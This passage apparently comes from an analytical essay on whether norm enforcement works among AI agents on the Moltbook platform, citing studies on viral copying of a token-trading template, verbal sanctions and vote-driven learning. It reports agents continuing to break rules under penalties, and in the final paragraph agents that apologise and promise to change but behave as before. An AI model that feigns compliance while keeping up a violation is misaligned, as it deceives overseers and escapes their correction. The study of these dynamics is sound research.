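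Copying can also be much faster than in the human models. A strategy in Axelrod's games can at most double its numbers in a generation. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Moltbook, the social platform for agents, a template for trading a digital token made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February 2026, less than two weeks after the records begin. Some owners may have told their agents to trade the token, so copying between agents may not explain the whole surge. Either way, a group that relies on members noticing and punishing a new behaviour would have had very little time to react.

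Finally, the program in Axelrod's games always deducts points from agents that are punished. In Li and colleagues' simulation, penalties changed what agents believed, but the agents kept breaking the rule throughout the learning period. Sanctions on Moltbook are mostly verbal. Feng and colleagues counted 305 complaints about the trading template in communities devoted to other subjects. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions attracted more warnings than other posts. Neither result shows that the criticized agents changed their behavior.

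Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, checked whether Moltbook agents moved towards the kinds of post that had earned them the most votes and away from those that had earned the fewest. The agents moved no more than they would have with randomly shuffled votes. Feng and colleagues report that popular agents posted more after their most successful post, but an agent whose best post happened to come early would show the same pattern.

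Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise for a violation and promise to change but then behave as before. They suggest making the sanction harsher and watching what the agent does. If only the apology changes, the sanction isn't affecting anything the agent has a stake in.
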